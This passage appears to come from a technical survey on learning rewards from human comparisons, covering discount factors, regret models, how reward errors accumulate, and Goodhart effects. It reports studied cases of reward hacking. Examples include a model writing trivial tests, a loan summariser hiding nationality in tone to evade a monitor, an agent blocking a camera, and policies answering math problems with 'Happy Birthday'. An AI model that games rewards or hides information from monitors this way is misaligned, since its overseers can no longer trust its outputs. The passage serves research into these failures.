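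One simple game can't show how people judge robots or essays, and their choices also seem to depend on what they think they are supposed to judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed the question in a similar game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people. Partial return may describe the choices of the 2017 contractors, whose instructions stressed outcomes, better than it describes choices in the delivery game.

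A 2017 study found that learned rewards can give credit for behaviour that usually precedes success. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) treats this as further evidence that people look ahead. But a program made the comparisons behind that result, so it is not evidence about people.

Researchers who simulate evaluators have begun to allow for the doubts about partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories, on the grounds that labelling short segments by partial return doesn't match human judgement. Partial return and regret predict the same choice if two trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of a task without chance events. However, comparing whole trajectories reveals less about which steps made the difference.

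### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers fit sums of a learned reward to people's choices, whatever those people are judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what happens if those people judge regret. The procedure fits a function of single steps whose sums predict the choices. Negative regret is a sum of optimal advantages, so the function that fits is the optimal advantage function, A*. The developer then mistakes an estimate of A* for an estimate of the reward, r.

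If the estimate were exact, the mistake would do no harm. The highest value of A* in every state is 0, so no policy can have a return above 0, and a policy that takes a best action in every state has a return of exactly 0. This is true for any γ, so a developer who can't learn the discount factor from the comparisons doesn't need it. Training can even become easier, because the advantage shows immediately whether an action was good. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 noiseless comparisons than from the true reward.

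An advantage function estimated in practice has errors, and comparisons of equal-length segments still can't determine the constant added at every step. The highest estimated advantage in a state can therefore be above or below 0. In a task that can end, the consequences depend on loops, which are segments that finish in the state where they began. Suppose a robot takes a step towards its goal and then a step back. The true advantages are 0 and −2, so the robot should avoid this loop. But if the estimate is 1.1 too high at every step, the loop totals +0.2, which the robot can collect repeatedly.

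Without discounting, if a loop has a positive total reward, the trained policy never finishes, because repeating the loop increases its return without limit. If every loop has a negative total reward, the policy always finishes, even in tasks where it should continue. Discounting weakens these effects by an amount that depends on the effective horizon.

Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the choices were noisy, for 1,080 runs in total. In each run, they fitted a function to simulated choices based on regret and derived two policies from it. One maximised the sum of the fitted values, as if they were rewards. The other took the action with the highest fitted value in each state, which is the right way to use an advantage and isn't affected by adding a constant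 to every value.

The two policies performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In the 75 runs where their performance differed, the researchers expected the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the truly best policy finishes, to predict which policy did better. This prediction was correct 73 times, and in the other two runs both policies were close to optimal. Mistaking an advantage for a reward was therefore usually harmless in these small worlds, and when it did harm, it was nearly always because of a false incentive to finish or to carry on. Nobody has yet worked out what determines the sign of the best loop's total in a given task, so a developer can't rely on the mistake being harmless.

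One remedy is to let segments continue after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. In the earlier example, a robot that reaches the goal in one step and then rests for two has a partial return of −1, against −3 for a robot that is still on its way. Adding 2 to the reward for each step before the goal changes these totals to 1 and 3 and reverses the predicted choice, so the data can now rule out the shift. In 30 grid worlds, including such segments moved the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, but not to exactly 0. Subtracting that highest value from every fitted value in the state would make it 0, but Knox and colleagues advise against this because it could change the best policy if people judge segments by partial return.

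### A conversation as a series of single steps

Chatbots usually have conversations of several turns, and each answer affects what the user writes next, but developers have trained them to maximise the score of one response at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ = 0 between turns. Within a response, γ = 1 still applies to the tokens.

If the score is a reward, a discount factor of γ = 0 is hard to justify. A good clarifying question may earn little reward immediately but lead to a lot two turns later, and γ = 0 ignores that later reward. The comparisons can't be used to choose another value because each covers only one step. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. Picking the highest-scoring response is then correct, and the developer can run the same code without assuming that later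 turns don't matter.

Knox and colleagues prefer this interpretation because it is more consistent and because the regret model fits human choices better, but the choices they studied were about delivery vans. The advantage interpretation holds for replies only if the people comparing them consider how the conversation would continue and have a good idea of the best way to continue it. If people simply pick the nicer reply, the resulting score doesn't reflect such foresight, and training on one response at a time will be as short-sighted as it looks.

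The distinction would matter more if developers added up scores over several turns. A reward model for language learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so any amount that depends only on the prompt cancels in the comparison. This is harmless when training treats each prompt separately. But in a conversation, the prompt is everything said so far, which the policy's own replies help determine. With γ above 0, the policy could gain by steering towards conversations where this arbitrary amount is high, or by prolonging a conversation in which every reply has a positive score. As far as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues know, training on comparisons of multi-turn conversations is not yet widespread.

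### What evaluators would have to know

The regret model's strongest assumption is that people recognise optimal decisions. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less plausible for people with less expertise, and they deliberately made the delivery game hard enough to violate the assumption to some extent. The model also assumes that people ignore luck. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is a bad decision with a good outcome, so an evaluator could reasonably prefer either a clip of that or a clip of someone not buying a ticket, depending on whether the question is about the outcome or the decision.

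False beliefs cause a different kind of error from ignorance. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid. An evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a segment that moves left. A learning system that uses the real layout, and assumes that the evaluator knows it too, can fit this choice only with a large reward on the left, which treats the evaluator's false belief as a goal.

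Their alternative is the bootstrapped return, which adds the evaluator's own estimate of the future, V, to the rewards in the segment:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The system fits r and V together and doesn't assume that V is accurate. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, it recovered the same reward from two artificial evaluators with the same goal, even though only one of them assumed the wrap-around. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short segments to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels. The method's theory concerns trajectories that never end and determines the reward only up to a constant, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should finish a task.

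Fitting rewards as if people compared segments by partial return can reverse the order of the rewards when people also look ahead. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state the evaluator values at 1, while another gives 0.5 and leads to a state valued at −1. Adding reward and state value gives 1 for the first segment and −0.5 for the second, so the evaluator prefers the first, even though its reward is lower. If the dataset contains this pair often enough, the fitted reward will be higher for the first action than for the second.

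*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that people add up the discounted rewards in a segment and then estimate how well the policy they are watching would do from there. Evaluators need to know less than under the regret model, because they have to foresee what this policy will do next but don't have to know the optimal one. SP3O trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without fitting a reward model.

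The method makes the choice of segment length a compromise. Let N be the total number of steps that evaluators watch, L the length of a segment, and ν the largest error in their estimate of the future. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most

(1/(1−γ)) √(L ln(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) ν.

Longer segments reduce the influence of bad forecasts only gradually, and they leave fewer segments to average over. At γ = 0.99, 61% of the forecasting error still counts with 50-step segments, compared with 96% with five-step segments. In a simulated running task, the best segment length increased with the number of steps evaluators could watch, as the formula predicts.

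In three simulated robot tasks, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat three other methods that don't use a reward model when the tasks were longest. These experiments don't test the assumption about people, because a program made the choices, and its forecasts were the rewards that the policy later collected. Assmus and colleagues also had to choose the discount factor. They used 0.99 for two of the tasks and 0.999 for the third, a tenfold difference in effective horizon.

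## How the discounted return adds up reward errors

Comparisons often don't determine the discount factor, so the developer has to choose it, and that choice affects how much harm an error in r̂ can do. Training sums r̂ over every step of a trajectory, so an error too small to change the outcome of any single comparison can accumulate over hundreds of steps until it exceeds the reward for completing the whole task.

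### From visits to returns

How much an error contributes depends on how often the policy runs into it. The occupancy measure, η, counts these visits. For each state s and action a, it adds up the probability that the policy π takes that action in that state at step t, giving later steps less weight:

η^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The thermostat's simple policy passes through 65°F and 67°F once each, then cycles through 69, 71 and 70 forever. With γ = 0.9, its occupancy is 1 at 65°F, 0.9 at 67, 2.99 at 69, 2.69 at 71 and 2.42 at 70. The total is 10, as it is for every policy, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1−γ).

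Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use η to write the expected return, J_r(π), as a simple product. The expected reward at step t is the sum of r(s, a) over all states and actions, weighted by their probabilities at that step. Changing the order of summation collects all the visits to the same state and action:

J_r(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} η^π(s, a) r(s, a) = η^π · r

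The thermostat's reward is 1 at 69, 70 and 71°F and 0 at the other two temperatures, so its return is 2.99 + 2.42 + 2.69 = 8.1, as before. Because the return is linear in η, Karwowski and colleagues can also treat the search for the best policy as a geometry problem.

A policy visits the same states whichever reward scores it. The gap between its learned and true returns is therefore

J_r̂(π) − J_r(π) = η^π · (r̂ − r).

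The policy that never turns the heater off has a learned return of 11.3 and a true return of 1.9. Its total occupancy of the states above 90°F is 3.14, and r̂ is 3 too high in each of them. Multiplying the occupancy by this error gives 9.4, which is the whole gap between the two returns.

### How large the error can get

Suppose r̂ is within ε of r for every state and action. Every policy's total occupancy is 1/(1−γ), so its learned return differs from its true return by at most ε/(1−γ).

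The shortfall can be twice as large. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best policy under the learned one. Then

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) = [J_r(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest learned return. The other two are each at most ε/(1−γ), so the shortfall is at most 2ε/(1−γ). The same bound follows from two lemmas that Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* for the more general case in which the agent is also wrong about how the environment behaves.

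A policy's loss can come close to this bound. Suppose the true reward per step is 0.19 in one room and 0 in another. If r̂ is 0.1 too low in the first room and 0.1 too high in the second, the learned rewards are 0.09 and 0.1. The trained policy then stays in the second room and loses 0.19 per step, while the bound is 0.2 per step.

The loss is usually smaller, because errors that occur equally often under π* and π̂ cancel. The decomposition above also shows that the loss is at most (η^π̂ − η^π*) · (r̂ − r), which is zero if r̂ is 0.1 too high everywhere in a task that never ends.

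The factor 1/(1−γ) can make long horizons look more dangerous than they are, because the highest possible true return grows by the same factor. With true rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound on the shortfall from 2 to 20 and the highest possible true return from 10 to 100, so the bound stays at 20% of that return. A longer horizon does disproportionate harm when the error recurs at every step and the true reward comes only once or rarely.

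### A small average error is not enough

A developer doesn't know the largest error in r̂. Held-out comparisons give a rough idea of r̂'s average accuracy, but that average weights each state by how often it occurs in the data, while the return weights it by how often the new policy visits it.

Suppose that the learned reward r̂ is 3 too high in hot rooms and correct everywhere else, and that one step in 10,000 of the data comes from a hot room. The average error in the data is then 0.0003 per step. At γ = 0.99, the learned return is 0.03 too high for a policy that spends the same share of its time in hot rooms, but 300 too high for a policy that stays in a hot room from the start.

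In general, let δ be the average size of the reward error on the data, and suppose that each state-action pair's share of the policy's visits is at most C times its share of the data. The error in the policy's return is then at most Cδ/(1−γ). In the example, C is 10,000. If the policy visits any pair that is missing from the data, no finite C exists, and a low average error doesn't limit the error in the return. Training makes this worse because it changes which states and actions the policy visits.

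### A loop that outweighs the goal

An error in r̂ can do a lot of damage even if r̂ ranks the relevant segments correctly. Suppose a robot can immediately reach a goal that gives a reward of 5 and ends the task. It can also go round a loop whose true reward is zero, but r̂ assigns the loop 0.1 per step.

A 25-step segment that ends at the goal has a total learned reward of 5, if the other steps have zero reward, and 25 steps round the loop total 2.5. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a 92% chance that people prefer the goal segment. They do prefer it, so this comparison counts as a correct prediction. Comparing the loop with standing still would expose the error, because r̂ also gives a 92% chance that people prefer the loop, when they would have no reason to prefer either.

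The policy keeps acting after 25 steps. If it goes round the loop for ever, its learned return is 0.1/(1−γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. The goal is worth 5 in both cases. The best policy under r̂ therefore takes the goal at γ = 0.9 but stays in the loop at γ = 0.99, where its true return is 0. The switch happens at γ = 0.98, an effective horizon of 50 steps. Comparing single steps gives the same threshold, because delaying the goal by one step gains 0.1 and loses 5(1−γ). Christiano's team used 25-step segments and γ = 0.99 for Atari.

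Similar loops have appeared when people trained agents by giving them rewards directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, by Knox and Stone, studied tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Human trainers tended to give positive rewards, so with a high discount factor an agent could gain more by repeating a rewarded circuit than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem.

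One answer is to discount heavily. Knox and Stone (2014) later took a different approach and made simple tasks of this kind continue after the goal, which reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. Agents with longer horizons then learned very successfully in several user studies. The loop example shows why continuing the task can help. If the robot went back to the start after every goal, it could collect 5 each time, and with γ close to 1 the loop would give a higher return only if each round trip took more than about 50 steps.

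### Whether a shorter horizon protects

In the loop example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corrects the behaviour completely. Lowering γ can also help with the overheated room. The policy that never turns the heater off receives its false reward only after eleven steps, so it beats the sensible policy only when γ is above about 0.885.

This works because the true rewards in both examples are available immediately. If the goal is instead ten steps away, with no reward on the way, its discounted value falls to 5γ¹⁰, and the robot heads for it only if γ is between about 0.79 and 0.97. With a higher γ, the loop's rewards add up to more than the goal is worth, and with a lower γ, the goal is discounted so heavily that getting 0.1 per step now is worth more. If the goal is eighteen or more steps away, no discount factor makes the robot choose it.

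Karwowski and colleagues tested the effect of γ in small, randomly generated environments with 8 to 64 states. They picked γ at random between 0 and 1 and trained policies to maximise an imperfect reward more and more strongly. They measured how far the true return fell from its peak, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The fall was larger at higher γ. Their fitted line rises from about 0.003 at γ = 0 to 0.010 at γ = 1, with a slope clearly different from zero.

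But the correlation between γ and the fall was only 0.07, so γ accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The distance between the imperfect reward and the true one correlated with the fall at 0.29. This is weak support for using a shorter horizon as a safeguard. Random environments may also understate the danger, because chance moves the agent around too much for it to easily stay in one loop with an overestimated reward. The experiment also used the same γ for the true return, so it didn't penalise short-horizon policies for ignoring distant rewards.

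### What research on inaccurate models adds

The case for shorter horizons rests mostly on research into a different error, in which an agent plans with a model that is wrong about where its actions lead. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from a lower one, γ, that the agent uses to plan. If the agent knows the rewards, its shortfall is with high probability at most

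R_max (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n ).

Here R_max is the largest reward, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is now the chance that the bound fails. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ for some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and the second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. An intermediate γ can give the lowest total, and the best γ rises as the agent collects more data. The second term grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong transition can make the plan's estimate of all later value wrong.

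Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and a γ_eval of 0.99. The agent estimated both the transitions and the rewards from 5 to 50 short trajectories. On average, the best γ for planning was below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. Such a short horizon does little harm in a random environment because an action's effects soon fade.

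Later studies extended the result:

- Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced it and got almost the same benefit by planning as if the agent would sometimes act at random. This makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's mistakes.
- *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state according to how much model error accumulates around it. This made learning significantly more efficient.
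- Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, consider an agent that faces a series of related tasks. As its model improves from one task to the next, it can plan further ahead.

The theory doesn't apply directly to learned rewards. Jiang and colleagues argue that a lower γ prevents overfitting by reducing the number of policies that could be optimal. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so only one policy is left. This argument requires the reward to be known and fixed. They note that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ. The reward errors in their experiments were also random, so they shrink with more data, whereas a learned reward has errors that more data of the same kind would not remove.

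Replacing their second term with the bound for reward errors shows how much this matters. Write H for the planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), and H_eval for the horizon that defines success. If the agent knows the transitions and r̂ is within ε of a true reward between 0 and R_max, the shortfall is at most

R_max (H_eval − H) + 2εH.

Shortening the horizon by one step reduces the second term by 2ε and increases the first by R_max, so the guarantee is best at the full horizon unless the errors exceed half of the largest reward. Because the guarantee is for the worst case, a shorter horizon can still be better in a particular task, as in the loop example. But to choose one, the developer would need to know something about where the errors are and how soon the true rewards arrive.

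### The price of short-sightedness

*Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) shows that a short horizon can lead an agent to a worse total reward even when the reward is exactly right. In its grid world, an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches a goal, but only −0.5 per step while it stands in a puddle. Walking to the goal gives the best total, −6.5. With a discount factor γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and ends up with −11. An observer might mistake this for over-optimisation of a faulty reward, but it is caused only by the low discount factor.

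Raising γ can also cause practical problems. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Tessler and Mannor trained agents with different discount factors and scored them on the undiscounted total reward. Performance was best around γ = 0.99. Lower values made the agents short-sighted, and higher values made neural network training unstable. Discounting is therefore partly a way to keep the algorithm stable, and the resulting horizon may have little to do with what people want or how accurate r̂ is.

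Their remedy is to learn a substitute reward that already takes the long-term total into account, so that an agent with a short horizon behaves well on the original task. Optimal advantages also take it into account, which is why an agent can act sensibly on them without looking ahead. They fit the substitute reward to pairs of trajectories ranked by their true totals, which requires access to the true reward. The loss is logistic, like the Bradley–Terry loss, but uses discounted sums.

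### Optimising one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", uses this idea to guard against faulty rewards. It trains each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. An action therefore gets no credit for the higher rewards it actually leads to later. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look promising to the overseer.

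The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the second reward also influenced how the model wrote tests, so it learned to write correct but trivial ones, and its code did badly on high-quality tests it hadn't seen. MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this may have affected learning in subtle ways.

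In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced summaries that described the same facts in a more negative tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. With MONA, the accuracy was about the best possible without that information, and changing the nationality in the application didn't affect the decisions.

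The monitor's penalty for any mention of nationality probably did not cause the model to hide the information in the tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information there.

The third environment is the closest to the loop example, because the researchers could vary the horizon. In a grid world, an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can get the reward for both boxes by pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. Longer horizons made this trick more likely. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, the agent performed well without the trick at some horizons.

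MONA removes the incentive to steer towards states where later rewards will be too high, but ordinary mistakes can still add up. If the overseer misjudges the long-term value of every action by up to ε, the policy can lose up to 2ε with each decision, and up to 2ε/(1−γ) over a long trajectory. MONA also doesn't help when a single action is enough to exploit the reward. In the programming task, for instance, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

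The overseer's approval also must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The trained model soon learned to pass nationality on to the copy, and the problem returned.

The drawback of MONA is that the policy can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a blunder. Such a move would be hard or impossible to learn with MONA. In early 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and suggested better monitoring instead. They expected the method to become useful once people could no longer detect many of the ways a system exploits its reward.

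### One score per response

Reward errors don't accumulate when a language model receives one score for a whole response. With γ = 1, the learned return is r̂(x, y), so the error enters once, however many tokens the response has. If every score is within ε of the true one, the shortfall is at most 2ε, though ε can still be large.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers have rarely explored other values of γ for language models. If each token counts as a step, a lower γ multiplies the final score R of a response with T tokens by γ^(T−1). At γ = 0.999, a 500-token response with a score of 2 has a return of 1.21, while a 1,000-token response with a score of 3 has a return of 1.10, so the shorter response has the higher return despite its lower score.

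Yang and colleagues suggest that discounting might be a simple way to control length, but it would need care with scores learned from comparisons. A score of −2 becomes −1.21 after 500 tokens and −0.74 after 1,000, so discounting favours the longer response when scores are negative. Comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every score, and unless the developer fixes it, its arbitrary value determines whether the policy learns to be brief or to ramble.

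### The sum or the minimum of step rewards

Errors can accumulate again if a reward model scores every step of a response, as process reward models do for mathematical reasoning. These models usually learn from labels on individual steps instead of comparisons, but a policy trained on the sum of their scores can exploit them in the same way.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on human judgements of whether each step was correct. In one example, a nine-step response with a wrong solution, the first three steps only describe how to approach the problem but receive high scores. Each step's return is the sum of the scores from that step onwards. The first three steps have returns of 2.5, 1.6 and 0.8, while all six solution steps have negative returns. Training on these returns makes the opening more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so the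 policy learns to talk about the problem without solving it.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the discounted sum with the minimum. A response is then only as good as its worst step, and steps after the worst one have a return of 0. To implement this without changing the rest of the code, they multiplied each step's score r_i by a weight and added up the results with γ = 1:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

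Here T is a temperature. When T is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The training runs used T = 0.1. In the nine-step example, even T = 1, which spreads the weight more evenly, gives every step a negative return, and the first wrong step has the lowest.

Taking the minimum of the step scores also stops errors from adding up. If every step's score is within ε of the correct one, the lowest score is within ε of the correct lowest score, however many steps there are. Adding more well-rated steps can't raise the lowest score.

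The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model. The trained models' results come from the best version saved during training, except for the summed scores.

| Training | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% by step 80 |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Checkable final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores, plus checkable answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

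Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and adding checkable answers didn't prevent it. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training on checkable answers in about 30% as many steps. Part of the added stability may come from the smaller range of the returns, which makes neural networks easier to train whether or not the scores contain errors.

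The number of steps could still distort training through the baseline, an average that the algorithm subtracts from the rewards to judge whether a response did better than expected. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average at every step, responses with more steps lost more reward, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step. The undetermined constant in a reward learned from segments causes the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues avoided it by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum response length.

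Taking the minimum delayed exploitation of the reward model but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the step scores were still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. This happened in every run that used only step scores.

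Supplying checkable answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept the training in the table stable. In another run, with a different base model and doubled step scores, training still collapsed at step 365, shortly after long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check.

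## Why choosing the highest-scoring behaviour selects errors

A learned reward is too high for some behaviour and too low for other behaviour. Best-of-n sampling and training both favour behaviour with a high score, and a positive error raises the score, so they also favour behaviour whose reward is too high. As a result, the errors don't cancel out in what the policy does. The same effect occurs when someone picks the highest-scoring item from a fixed list, even without time steps or discounting.

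Suppose three responses each have a true value of 0, and a reward model scores each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In auctions this effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to best-of-n, where drawing more responses makes it more likely that the winner's score is far too high.

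In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold reward, a stand-in for the true one, and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, with a learned score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a response about a tornado highest, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though. Out of 30,000, the highest-scoring response was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

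### How much of a high score is real

Let a response's score be X + Z, where X is its true value and Z is an independent error. If both have normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value of a response with score s is

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The expected true gain is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences in value. If X is the true value and Z is the error, so that the score is X + Z, this share is the slope of the line that best predicts true value from score. The slope is Cov(X, X + Z) / Var(X + Z), which equals Var(X) / Var(X + Z) because X and Z are independent.

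Best-of-100 sampling selects the highest-scoring of 100 responses. If each score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is about 3.5. Differences in true value account for half of the variance in scores, so the expected true value of the selected response is half its expected score, or about 1.8. The other half is error, even though errors average 0 over all responses.

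If the error variance is 3, the standard deviation of the scores is 2 and the expected top score rises to 5.0. But only a quarter of the variance comes from real differences, so the expected true value is 1.25. The less accurate reward model gives a higher top score but a worse response. With a perfect reward model, both would be 2.5.

| Responses drawn | Top score (error variance 1) | Its true value | Top score (error variance 3) | Its true value |
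|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 1.9 |

A developer therefore shouldn't use the learned score to judge how good the chosen behaviour is. This mistake is common elsewhere. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that 53 of 55 papers from *Management Science* used an estimated model both to choose a policy and to calculate its benefits. The reported benefits can be large and spurious even if the model is accurate and well calibrated and the researchers split their data.

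If the variances are known, the estimate is easy to correct. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which here halves every score when the error variance is 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that this adjustment makes selecting noise the easiest such problem to solve. But halving every score doesn't change their order, so best-of-100 still returns the same response. The adjustment changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 becomes 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 becomes 1.

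### Why noise alone doesn't cause a decline

True value never falls in the table. Each extra point of score adds half a point of true value in one case and a quarter in the other. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, the gold reward would always rise with the learned score, whereas in their experiments it eventually fell. Changing the variances can't reproduce that fall. Even if the errors were correlated with the true values, jointly normal variables would give a straight line, which can slope down throughout but can't rise and then fall.

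One possible cause of harm from over-optimisation is that extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of the error distribution determine whether over-optimising is useless or harmful. Another possible cause is a flaw that affects only the highest scores. Suppose the 90% of responses with the lowest learned scores have a true value of 0, the next 9% have a true value of 1, and the top 1% have a true value of −1. A randomly drawn response has an expected true value of 0.08. Choosing the highest-scoring of 17 responses raises this to 0.52, but choosing the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to −0.27, because the chosen response then comes from the flawed 1% in 63% of cases. Khalaf and colleagues also describe cases where, as optimisation increases, the true reward only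 rises, only falls, or falls and then rises.

The normal model also implies that a reward model's accuracy determines how much of the gain is real. If q is the share of variance from real differences, the reward model ranks a random pair of responses correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√q)/π. That probability is 75% for the first reward model in the example and 67% for the second.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, checked this relationship with ten reward models trained on data with different proportions of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold reward for the others. Under best-of-n, pairs with similar accuracy behaved differently. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as n increased, which is what the normal model predicts. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned rewards.

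### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

The regressional effect is the selection of noise described above. With a learned reward, it can arise because chance in a small set of comparisons makes some responses score too high. It affects every inexact measure, but when the errors are independent and normally distributed, it only makes the true gain smaller than the gain in score.

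The extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship between reward and true value no longer holds, and it can make true value decline. One cause is a reward model that is too simple. Suppose an answer's true value is ℓ − ℓ²/6, where ℓ is its length in hundreds of tokens. The value peaks at 300 tokens and is back to 0 at 600. If all the answers in the comparisons have fewer than 200 tokens, the longer one is always better, and a reward model that can only fit a straight line will keep giving higher scores to longer answers. As the policy's answers grow, they first improve and then get worse. Gao and colleagues had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expect extremal effects to explain most of the decline in their experiments.

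In the other form, the fitted relationship is correct within the range of the data but not outside it. For example, the feeding robot's reward worked in front of the mouth but not behind it.

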